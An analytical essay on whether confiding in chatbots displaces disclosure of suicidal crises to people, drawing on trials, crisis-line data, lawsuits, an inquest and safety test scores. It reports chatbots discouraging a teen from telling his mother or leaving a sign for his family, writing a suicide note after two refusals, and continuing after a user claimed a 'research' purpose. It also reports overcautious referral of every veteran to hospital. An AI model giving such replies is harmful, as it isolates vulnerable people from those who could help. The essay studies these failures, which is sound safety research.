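Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks, in conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. The assignments had no significant effect on how much people socialised. Those who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did socialise less, but they may have been socialising less already. As *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out, every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could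 not test whether using it at all affects how much people socialise.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), some participants talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, for 21 days while a control group did an unrelated activity. The researchers found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trials for disclosure. In one of them, 592 people each described a personal problem and named someone they would normally go to about it. Some then discussed the problem with an AI that agreed with and supported whatever they said, and the rest with an AI that stayed neutral.

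Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering AI felt more strongly than the neutral group that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). This means that a typical person in the flattering group scored higher than about 60% of the neutral group. They also expected to need more effort to make their friend or relative understand (d = 0.18). Displacement could plausibly work this way, because people who feel they have already talked about a problem have less reason to raise it with someone else.

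Ibrahim and colleagues did not check whether anyone called family less often. In a second trial, 1,364 people used a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, for three weeks. By the end, those with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent just as much time with others. Participants discussed problems such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and people might handle suicidal thoughts very differently.

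These comparisons are between two styles of AI, so they don't show what would happen if people had no AI. They suggest that the amount of displacement depends partly on how a company designs its chatbot.

When a chatbot does take a person's place, the user may miss out on relief from loneliness as well as the chance that someone will notice a problem. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 first-year university students each spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

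### Following users for a year

The trials lasted a few weeks, and habits of confiding might take much longer to change. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured self-disclosure, or how much users shared personal thoughts and experiences with chatbots.

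Users who disclosed more to chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person. The link was weak, with each standard deviation of additional disclosure associated with 0.15 standard deviations less time with people. Zhang and colleagues say their results are consistent with displacement. However, they only asked about time with other people in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen since the first. Someone who had just moved to a new city might see few people and so tell a chatbot more. Nearly 63% of the original participants had also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them.

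In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, so they were better able to study the order of events. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company. An increase in chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, measured by a single question, but it did not significantly predict a drop on their broader measure of social connection.

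There is some evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and weaker evidence that chatbots isolate people. Neither team asked whether participants had told another person about a crisis.

### Calls to crisis lines

Crisis lines in the United States are getting busier, whereas they might be getting quieter if chatbots were taking large numbers of disclosures away from them. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, were 15% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*, a report from GAO, the US government's audit office, also found that contacts with federal hotlines rose in 2025.

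This rules out a collapse in the use of crisis lines, but some people may still be confiding in chatbots instead of calling. The 988 number only started in July 2022, and more people have presumably heard of it each year. Without chatbots, its volume might have risen by 25% rather than 15%. Chatbots also give out the number, so they could send some people to 988 while keeping others away. Government decisions also affect the volume. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) describes how the Trump administration ended a 988 service for young LGBTQ people in July 2025, while its use was growing.

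*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) estimates that fewer than one in five people in a crisis contact the line. Friends and relatives hear far more disclosures than the line does, but nobody counts them.

In one case, software does seem to have brought more people forward. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* cites a study by Habicht and colleagues, which found that a self-referral chatbot increased referrals to talking therapy in England's National Health Service. The increase was especially large among minority groups, including bisexual and non-binary people, and people from gender minorities valued not having to approach a human first. Some of the researchers had developed the chatbot, however. It also sits on the therapy service's website, where its users had already gone looking for help, and it passes what they type to the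 service. ChatGPT's users may not be looking for help, and what they type stays in the chat.

### When would the gains cancel the losses?

A small model can show how displacement and rehearsal combine. Let *h* be the share of people in trouble who would have told another person if they had no chatbot. Let *d* be the share of those people who now tell only the chatbot, and let *g* be the share of the otherwise silent who tell a person because of the chatbot. Disclosure to people then changes by

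(1 − *h*) × *g* − *h* × *d*

and it falls only if *h* × *d* is larger than (1 − *h*) × *g*.

This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 people. If *h* is 0.4, 400 of them would have told someone and 600 would have stayed silent. If *d* is 0.3, the chatbot displaces 120 of the 400 disclosures. To make up for that, 120 of the 600 silent people would have to tell someone, so the break-even value of *g* is 0.2. If only 10% of the silent people do, there are 60 new disclosures against the 120 lost, and the number who tell someone falls from 400 to 340. If 30% do, it rises to 460.

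The break-even point depends heavily on how open people were to begin with. The next table, whose figures are also invented, keeps *d* at 0.3 and changes only *h*.

| Would have told a person (*h*) | Disclosures lost per 1,000 people | Share of the silent who must speak to break even (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 10% |
| 40% | 120 | 20% |
| 50% | 150 | 30% |
| 75% | 225 | 90% |

A chatbot that persuades one in ten of the silent to speak can do more good than harm among very secretive people, but at the same rate of displacement, almost no amount of encouragement would make up for the loss among people who mostly confide in each other. At Hallford and colleagues' average disclosure rate of 45.9%, the break-even value of *g* would be about 0.85 times *d*, though people who confide in chatbots may differ from the people included in that average.

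Detection can also change when the number of people who tell someone stays the same. Suppose half of the 120 people who now keep quiet would otherwise have told someone who got them help, but only a third of the 120 new disclosures reach such a person. Then 60 people lose help and 40 gain it. The model also leaves out delay. A woman who tells her husband in June what she would have told him in March still counts as having told someone, but she may have missed three months of help.

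### A study that could measure it

In 2025 *The Rise of AI Companions* called for research on whether frequent chatbot use leads people to delay seeking help. More than a year later, *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) noted that researchers had still paid little attention to whether repeated AI support strengthens or displaces people's connections with each other.

A useful trial would recruit people who had recently had suicidal thoughts and encourage a random half of them to talk to a chatbot when they were distressed. The other half might get a journal. Every week, both groups would report whether they had told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, whom they told, and on what day. The researchers couldn't stop the second group from using ChatGPT, so they would also need to record how much each person used it.

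Comparing the two groups would show the net effect on disclosure, but not *d* and *g* separately. If 40% of both groups told someone, the chatbot might have had no effect, or, as in the example, it might have stopped 30% of those who would otherwise have told someone and led 20% of the others to speak up. To separate *d* from *g*, the researchers could ask everyone before the trial how likely they were to tell someone in the coming month. A drop in disclosure among those who had expected to tell someone would mainly reflect *d*, and a rise among those who had expected to stay silent would mainly reflect *g*. This method works better the more accurately people can predict their own behaviour.

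The trial would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 34%, and more to examine talkers and silent people separately. Researchers also couldn't ethically collect weekly reports of suicidal thoughts and do nothing when someone is in danger. But once participants know that a researcher may step in, some will tell the researcher less, and others will have told a person simply by filling in the form.

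## What do the deaths of people who confided in chatbots show?

Nobody seems to have run such a trial, and much of the public argument therefore rests on individual deaths. A chat log can show what someone wrote in their last months and when. Without one, families have to piece this together from memory. But most of what the public knows about these logs comes from grieving relatives or from lawyers in ongoing lawsuits, who chose which parts to release.

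### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide on 4 February 2025, aged 29. She had left her job as a public health policy analyst in Washington the year before, spent the summer travelling, and begun to complain of anxiety and sleeplessness in the autumn. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and her father helped her find a therapist. He is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, so the family was unusually well placed to notice a suicidal crisis.

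In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, an August 2026 NPR story on Michigan Public, Laura Reiley says her daughter Sophie had used the word "depression" by Thanksgiving but hid how bad it was from her parents and her best friend. Reiley says Sophie's therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

The headline is an overstatement, because her parents did learn of one crisis. Reiley told Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, that Sophie phoned from West Virginia on 14 December 2024 and said she had considered suicide. Her parents immediately drove there and picked her up. Sophie called it a passing thought and convinced them that she was better, but they had no way to check whether that was true.

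The chat log might have given them one. Sophie used ChatGPT for recipes, cover letters and puppy names. She also used a prompt she had found on Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. She told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery and, according to Reiley, that she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving, which fell on 28 November. If she wrote this before the holiday, as the wording suggests, the log contained a plan at least two weeks before the call from West Virginia. Parents who knew about the plan would have had good reason to doubt that the thought was passing.

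ChatGPT praised Sophie's courage in sharing her suicidal thoughts and gave her six steps. It told her to talk to a therapist, think about medication, write a safety plan with the numbers of people she trusted, and call 988. Much of this was standard advice, but she already had a therapist and was hiding her suicidal thoughts from them. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot should have explored why Sophie didn't want to tell anyone. ChatGPT refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked.

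Neither interview reveals whether OpenAI's software flagged any of Sophie's messages. Even if it had, the company would not have told the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported, seven months after her death, that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement. ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature, which can notify someone the user has chosen, did not exist until May 2026.

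After Sophie died, her family searched her texts, voicemails, journals and files for an explanation. About six months later, her best friend thought to look for a ChatGPT log and found nearly 1,800 pages.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee that the family had no idea he was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week later, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool.

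Adam's family had noticed that he was withdrawn in his last month and more serious than usual, according to Oman Observer's *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, a reprint of a New York Times story. But there were innocent explanations. A bowel condition had led him to switch to online schooling, so he was at home more and often slept late. His grades had improved, and he went to the gym with his brother almost every night. His mother, a social worker and therapist, did not realise how much he was suffering.

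OpenAI disputes how hidden the crisis was. According to the company's court filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him (Insurance Journal, 2025). Mashable reports OpenAI's argument that those around him failed to respond to "his obvious signs of distress." The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, quotes him telling ChatGPT that nobody else knew of his suicide attempts. Both of Adam's statements could be true if he had hinted at his distress to people without mentioning the attempts. Both come from his messages to ChatGPT, and each side chose the passages that helped its case.

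The complaint sets out what he disclosed and when. He began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was writing to it about emptiness and loneliness by late autumn. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. On 10 March 2025 he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and it told him that he was describing suicidal ideation. He reported suicide attempts on 22, 24 and 27 March.

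### What ChatGPT told Adam about his parents

The most serious allegation about detection concerns 27 March, when, according to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT about a difficult discussion with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let’s make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

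OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the quoted chats are selective and need more context, but does not call them false. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. One of the family's lawyers told PolitiFact that OpenAI was being disingenuous in trying to shift liability.

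The allegation and the answer don't contradict each other. The New York Times found that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended that Adam tell someone but deterred him at key moments, and even according to the complaint, it made "gentle suggestions to reach out for help." OpenAI's total counts suggestions to contact helplines and trusted people together, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT suggested his parents. One reply on the afternoon when Adam was thinking of letting his family find out might matter more than a hundred helpline messages over several months.

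Other counts from the log are no more decisive. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* cites a Washington Post analysis that found 74 warnings against suicide, but the analysis may have counted something narrower than OpenAI did. The complaint emphasises that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but those mentions could include messages urging him to call a suicide helpline.

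OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*). This could explain the mixture of good and bad advice. People who confide in a chatbot for months are therefore the most exposed to this weakness.

### What OpenAI could have seen

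The complaint claims that OpenAI's software scored every message Adam sent and flagged 377 for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored his age, 16.

If these figures are right, OpenAI could have identified Adam as a user in danger even with a very strict threshold, because one message is enough to trigger an alarm and 23 of his passed the 90% mark. The software still missed some of the clearest signs. It gave a score of zero to a photograph from his last night that showed what he intended to do. The figures come from the family's lawyers and don't show how many users in no danger would have passed the same threshold.

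The complaint also says that analysing whole conversations would have revealed increasing isolation and farewell behaviour. This claim is about what OpenAI could have done, whereas the complaint presents the message scores as records made at the time.

A high score did not mean that a person would read the chat. When the New York Times asked when OpenAI's staff might view a conversation, the company pointed to a help page that gave four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, a request from the user, legal reasons, and improving the model. The page did not list danger to the user as a reason. Adam's mother told the newspaper she was devastated that there was no system to alert her.

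### An inquest in England

Lawsuits present each side's best case, so it is useful to compare them with an inquest, where a coroner establishes how someone died. Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about ways to die hours earlier. According to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, police found that he had used it at about half past midnight, and they found 14 farewell messages to family and friends on his phone. His parents told the court they had not known he was struggling.

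ChatGPT suggested that he seek help, but continued after he said his questions were for research. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, said it applied "an element of worry" about the questions, "but it certainly doesn't stop the conversation" (The Guardian, 2026).

The inquest heard that he asked a chatbot for information on one night and gave an innocent reason, whereas the users in the other two cases confided in one for months. He might have asked a search engine the same questions, so the case is weak evidence that a chatbot replaced a conversation with a person. It does show that a chat log can contain a warning even when the user never confided in the chatbot.

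The three cases would also have left very different amounts of time for someone to act.

| Person | Clear warning in the log | Time from warning to death | When someone read the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg | Plan to die after Thanksgiving | Nearly ten weeks or more | About six months after death |
| Adam Raine | First attempt he reported | 20 days | About a week after death |
| Luca Cella Walker | Questions about ways to die | Hours | During the police investigation |

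Ten weeks would have given a company time to have a trained person read Sophie's messages and decide whom to contact. In Luca's case, a reviewer would have had to recognize that the stated research purpose was an excuse and reach someone in the middle of the night.

### Would they have told someone otherwise?

These logs show that a person can describe a suicidal crisis to a chatbot in detail while nobody who could help knows about it. We can't tell from them whether the same person would have told someone if there had been no chatbot.

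Reiley thinks her daughter would have done so. She told Hepburn that Sophie used ChatGPT as a "release valve" that let her keep her secret. She told NPR that without ChatGPT, more would probably have spilled over into Sophie's relationships with her friend, her therapist or her parents. This is plausible and fits the trial in which people who had talked to a flattering AI felt less need to talk a problem through again. Reiley chose not to sue OpenAI, so she has no damages to win, but she campaigns for regulation.

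But her account also includes good reasons to think Sophie would have stayed silent anyway. Sophie was deeply ashamed of falling apart after a successful life, and shame kept people quiet long before ChatGPT. She played down her suicidal thoughts in December, when her parents already knew about them and had driven to another state to help her. She had been using ChatGPT for months when she made that call, so confiding in it did not stop her from telling her parents something.

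Adam's case supports both sides more strongly. He told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and OpenAI's filing also refers to suicidal thoughts that began years before he used ChatGPT. If so, he hid them from his parents for most of that time without a chatbot's help.

By March 2025, however, he seems to have wanted his family to notice. He told ChatGPT that he had leaned towards his mother so that she would see an injury from an attempt, and that she had said nothing. Three days later he wrote about leaving something for his family to find. Displacement is much easier to believe here than in Sophie's case, because he stated a specific intention to be discovered and ChatGPT discouraged it. Nobody can know whether he would have acted on that intention, or whether his family would have understood what they found.

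Even a clear disclosure might not have saved either of them, though it would have given others a chance to help. Roughly 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the week before, according to a study cited in Stacey Freedenthal's *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). That would be nearly 5,000 of the almost 50,000 people who died by suicide in the country in 2023.

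Applying an alert system to existing logs also can't show how well it would work, because people wrote those messages believing that nobody would read them. If Sophie had known that ChatGPT might alert her parents, she might have told it less, or she might have told her parents more.

### Why the known cases are unrepresentative

The known logs of people telling chatbots about a suicidal crisis come almost entirely from people who died, because relatives and police search a phone after a death. When someone tells ChatGPT about a crisis and recovers, nobody has any reason to look for the conversation, and the person may never mention it.

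Suppose that 100,000 suicidal people confide in a chatbot, and that 100 of them would have died if it hadn't existed. If the chatbot causes 20 more deaths, there will be 120 logs of people who confided in it and died, and if it prevents 20, there will be 80. The number of these logs therefore can't show whether the chatbot caused or prevented deaths overall, unless we also know how many people would have died without it. The content of a log can still show that particular replies were dangerous.

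The published cases are also a small part of the deaths that probably fit the description. In his testimony, Matthew Raine cited Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. That is 11% of suicides worldwide, which numbered about 720,000 in 2023, or 13,800 a week. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Altman gave the estimate, nearly 9% of the world's population. The estimate does not look like a count of logs, because it is close to what one would get by assuming that users die by suicide about as often as everyone else and that all those who do tell ChatGPT first. The second assumption is very unlikely.

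Even if the true number were only 1% of his estimate, there would be about 780 such deaths a year. Freedenthal found 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots between March 2023 and December 2025. A case becomes public only if someone finds the log, thinks it matters, and talks to a journalist or a lawyer. Families are more likely to do this when the chatbot said something shocking than when it gave a helpline number and little else.

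More cases have appeared since. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The lawsuits may produce better evidence if courts release whole transcripts, but people who sue are not a representative sample. Coroners could reduce this bias by checking for chatbot logs after every suicide in a region, whether or not the family suspects anything. That would show how many of the dead had confided in a chatbot, and how long before they died. Coroners would still need comparable information about people who survived.

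### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Freedenthal collected several survivors' accounts, including one from a woman who told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had several times stopped her from killing herself. Another woman, who had lost her partner to suicide, wrote that being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police mattered to her survival.

The most detailed account is an anonymous essay by a software engineer. She had decided to end her life and showed her suicide note to ChatGPT, which argued against each of her reasons using things she had told it in earlier conversations. Her long history of confiding in it seems to have made its replies more persuasive, though in Adam's case such a history may have weakened the safeguards.

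Freedenthal has spoken to more than one person helped in this way, and she believes them. She also warns that anecdotes can't be generalised, and that one popular story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax written by ChatGPT. A sincere survivor can also be mistaken about the cause, because suicidal crises often pass, and someone who was typing to a chatbot when the crisis eased may credit the chatbot.

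Freedenthal also cites a study in which 3% of participants reported that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. This is probably the survey of 1,006 students mentioned in the New York Times story about Adam, in which case 3% would be about 30 people. All the students used Replika, a companion chatbot, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT. The Times reports only that some students no longer had suicidal thoughts, not that the chatbot stopped them from attempting suicide.

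The students volunteered this information in answer to other questions. No question about suicide had prompted them, which makes their answers more credible in one respect, but others with similar experiences may not have mentioned them. The survey had no comparison group of students without Replika, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway. It also has the opposite bias to the lawsuits, because nobody who had died could answer it and students whom Replika had upset were more likely to have stopped using it before the survey.

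Even in the case with the best outcome, the danger went undetected by the people around her. The software engineer had confided only in ChatGPT, so her husband and doctors knew no more about the danger than Sophie's therapist did. If her suicidal thoughts came back, her safety would again depend on what the chatbot said.

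## Do people seek human help when a chatbot tells them to?

When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the most common safeguard is to refer them to human help. A referral keeps the conversation private, which matters to people who fear what a listener will do, but it can lead to early detection only if the person acts on it.

The main chatbots are trained to give much the same reply. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR, in the story on Michigan Public, that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for harmful information, encourage users to contact a trusted person or a professional, and direct them to local crisis services such as 988. Anthropic trains Claude to respond with empathy and point users towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. A banner in Claude's app also lets users open a chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or look up local services.

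Chatbots can also explain what a helpline will do with what a caller says, a sensitive subject for someone afraid of being sent to hospital. An OpenAI help page describes crisis lines as confidential and tells readers to check each service's terms. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it counted it as an improvement that the model did not promise that a call would never lead to contact with the emergency services. A false promise might persuade someone to call once, but they would then have little reason to trust the chatbot's next suggestion.

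### How reliably chatbots give the right reply

OpenAI's score of 91% for GPT-5 dates from October 2025. Later scores can't simply replace it, because OpenAI keeps changing its tests and marking standards and warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released that September, did at least as well as the previous model on every safety test, and significantly better in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the danger.

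OpenAI has worked mainly on long conversations and indirect signs of risk, the weaknesses that Adam Raine's case exposed. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an update in May raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. ChatGPT can now use short notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time.

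OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for these increases. A 50% rise could take the safe share from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. In October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. Since 95% can't rise by half, the tests in May must have been much harder or measured something else.

Even a perfect score would mean only that the replies met OpenAI's standards. The clinicians OpenAI asked to rate replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so some replies that pass will look wrong to a competent psychiatrist.

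Anthropic reports that when a single message suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, its Claude model Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time on its own and 100% of the time in Claude's app. The app adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Long conversations with simulated users were much harder for the model.

| Model | Appropriate throughout, no system prompt | Appropriate throughout, Claude's app |
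|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (±3) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 100% |

The two columns differ by more than the margins of error, while most differences between models fall within them. Other companies build products on Claude, and people who confide in those products may get replies closer to the first column unless the developer adds similar instructions. The tests left out some of Anthropic's other safeguards, and margins as wide as 14 points suggest a sample of only about 50 conversations.

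Newer models aren't always better at this. Anthropic found some regressions on suicide and self-harm in Fable 5 and largely dealt with them by rewriting the system prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, though it still directed them to human support. A user looking for a reason not to call could find one in such a reply. But the model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor did. Many of the young Australians who hid such thoughts from their clinicians said that nobody had asked about them.

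Outside researchers have set stricter tests. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) checked whether 30 replies from each of three chatbots contained every element of a good crisis response. ChatGPT gave a complete response in 12, Google's Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4. An incomplete reply may still have included a helpline, so a chatbot could do poorly on this test and still score highly on tests that only measure whether a reply was safe.

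Chatbots can also refer people too forcefully. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, recommended hospital for every veteran in a test, whatever their level of risk. Many therapy clients hid suicidal thoughts because they feared being put in hospital, so advice like that could make people stop talking about theirs.

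### When the crisis banner failed to appear

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care, and recorded whether it showed a "Help is available" banner linking to 988 when a patient described suicidal thoughts.

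In one invented case, a 27-year-old had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and wanted help. The banner appeared in all 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex. When the researchers added normal blood test results but left the danger unchanged, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

They then examined 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions. The banner appeared for only four cases and in none of the 160 replies to the other ten. Six cases described active suicidal thoughts with a specific method, and only one of these triggered the banner. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method.

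ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in all 32 replies about the 27-year-old, including those without the banner. The physicians who set the standard considered this acceptable. One reply in the version with blood tests told the patient that the results were normal and did not suggest a medical cause for the thoughts. But the replies without the banner lacked an immediate route to a crisis counsellor, and waiting a day or two can be dangerous for someone with a method in mind.

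Ramaswamy and colleagues do not establish why blood tests made a difference. Perhaps the extra medical detail made the software that controls the banner less likely to classify the message as a crisis. The researchers used written cases instead of real patients and made ChatGPT choose one of four levels of urgency, so ordinary users might see different results. According to Medical Brief, OpenAI replied that it continuously updates the model, so the fault may no longer exist. The study is still good evidence that a small change unrelated to the risk can take a safeguard from working every time in a test to failing every time.

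### What people did after a referral

The best available evidence on whether people follow such advice is Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of 202 people who had used chatbots for emotional support. Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of them, and a large majority of that group thought a chatbot should do so. But the survey found no evidence that people who reported more of these suggestions were more likely to have contacted a professional or a trusted person, or to have delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges.

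Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly linked to contacting a trusted person. The team expressed these links as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between groups. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double, so a rate of 30% would rise to 46%, not 60%. The last column below applies each ratio to an invented starting rate of 30%.

| The chatbot suggested | The person reported contacting | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | If 30% would have done so otherwise |
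|---|---|---|---|
| Professional or crisis support | A professional | 1.09 (0.66 to 1.86) | 32% (22% to 44%) |
| Professional or crisis support | A trusted person | 0.91 (0.59 to 1.39) | 28% (20% to 37%) |
| A friend, relative or peer | A trusted person | 2.00 (1.34 to 3.49) | 46% (36% to 60%) |

The intervals in the first two rows are wide, so although the survey found no sign that professional referral works, it couldn't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Only about 22 of the 202 people had never received such a suggestion, so the comparison was mostly between people who had received it more often and less often. Most participants were already in therapy or on medication, and some may have had no reason to look for another professional.

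The result for friends and relatives is statistically stronger, but it doesn't show that the suggestion caused the contact. The survey was cross-sectional, so it questioned people only once, and it relied on their memory of the past year. A woman who often talks to her sister might mention her to ChatGPT, then call her when ChatGPT suggests it, though she would have called anyway. A man with nobody close to him gives the chatbot no name to suggest and has no one to call. Many pairs like these would produce an odds ratio well above 1 even if the suggestions had no effect.

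The same problem could hide a real benefit of showing helpline numbers. Chatbots presumably show them most often to people in the worst state, who may find it hardest to contact anyone. If seeing a number made these people slightly more likely to seek help, they might still do so only as often as people who were less unwell, and the survey would find no difference.

Even contacting a professional was more strongly linked to a chatbot suggesting a friend or relative than to it suggesting a professional. A friend may have helped to arrange the appointment, or people with close friends may get more help of every kind. Some people's habit of ticking high numbers for everything doesn't easily explain the difference, because the survey asked about both kinds of suggestion in the same way.

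### What helplines can count

Helplines could count the callers who say a chatbot sent them. No such count seems to be public for 988, so we can't tell from its rising volume how many people follow ChatGPT's advice. Companies could count how many users tap a helpline link, but that would include people who close the page before speaking to anyone and miss those who remember the number and ring it later.

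Call centres also lack meaningful data on outcomes, including what support callers received, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). They are therefore unlikely to know the outcomes for callers sent by a chatbot.

The evidence that reaching 988 helps is stronger. Shastri (2026) reported in *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* that suicides among Americans aged 15 to 23 were 11% below projections in the line's first two and a half years, or nearly 4,400 fewer deaths. Other changes after the July 2022 launch could explain part of the gap. A federal official told Good Morning America that in studies the vast majority of suicidal callers said the call had helped and had stopped them from killing themselves. But those callers had already overcome whatever kept them from calling, and a chatbot's suggestion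 has to work on people who haven't.

### Why clinicians want more than a phone number

Sophie Rottenberg's ChatGPT log includes the number of the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother thinks she found ChatGPT's advice easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that chatbots do not connect people at risk to the right kind of help. She said someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk who can get them into care.

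Someone who is given a phone number still has to do the hardest part, which is to decide that the crisis is serious enough, start again with a stranger and find the words. They may be ashamed, exhausted or afraid. In Varadarajan's survey, 27.7% said they had turned to AI partly because they didn't think their concern was serious enough for professional help, a belief that repeating the phone number does not address.

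In medicine, a warm handoff means one professional introduces the patient to the next instead of giving out a number. A chatbot could do something similar by asking what makes contact difficult, helping the user choose a person who feels safe, and then drafting a short message to ask whether that person is free to talk. Varadarajan and colleagues propose testing this kind of help, along with helping users rehearse a difficult request. They warn that a chatbot shouldn't promise how the other person will respond or assume a relationship is safe, since the relative it suggests might be the one causing the harm.

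OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already suggests ways to start a conversation with someone the user trusts. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie's log, thinks ChatGPT also missed a chance to tell Sophie that many people in her position had found someone to trust when that seemed impossible. Whiteside wanted ChatGPT to help Sophie find a way to talk to her therapist or parents.

Wilcox goes further and suggests that companies work with services like 988 so that a trained person can join the chat and ask what is going on. This is still a form of referral if the user agrees first, but it would be escalation without the user's agreement.

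Staffing would be a serious obstacle. If each of the 1.2 million people a week implied by OpenAI's original estimate talked to a counsellor for 20 minutes, the conversations would take 400,000 hours a week. That would require more than 13,000 counsellors, each spending 30 hours a week in conversation. If one user in ten accepted the offer, about 1,300 counsellors would be enough. Pew reports that 71% of the 988 centres that answered a federal survey already have staffing problems.

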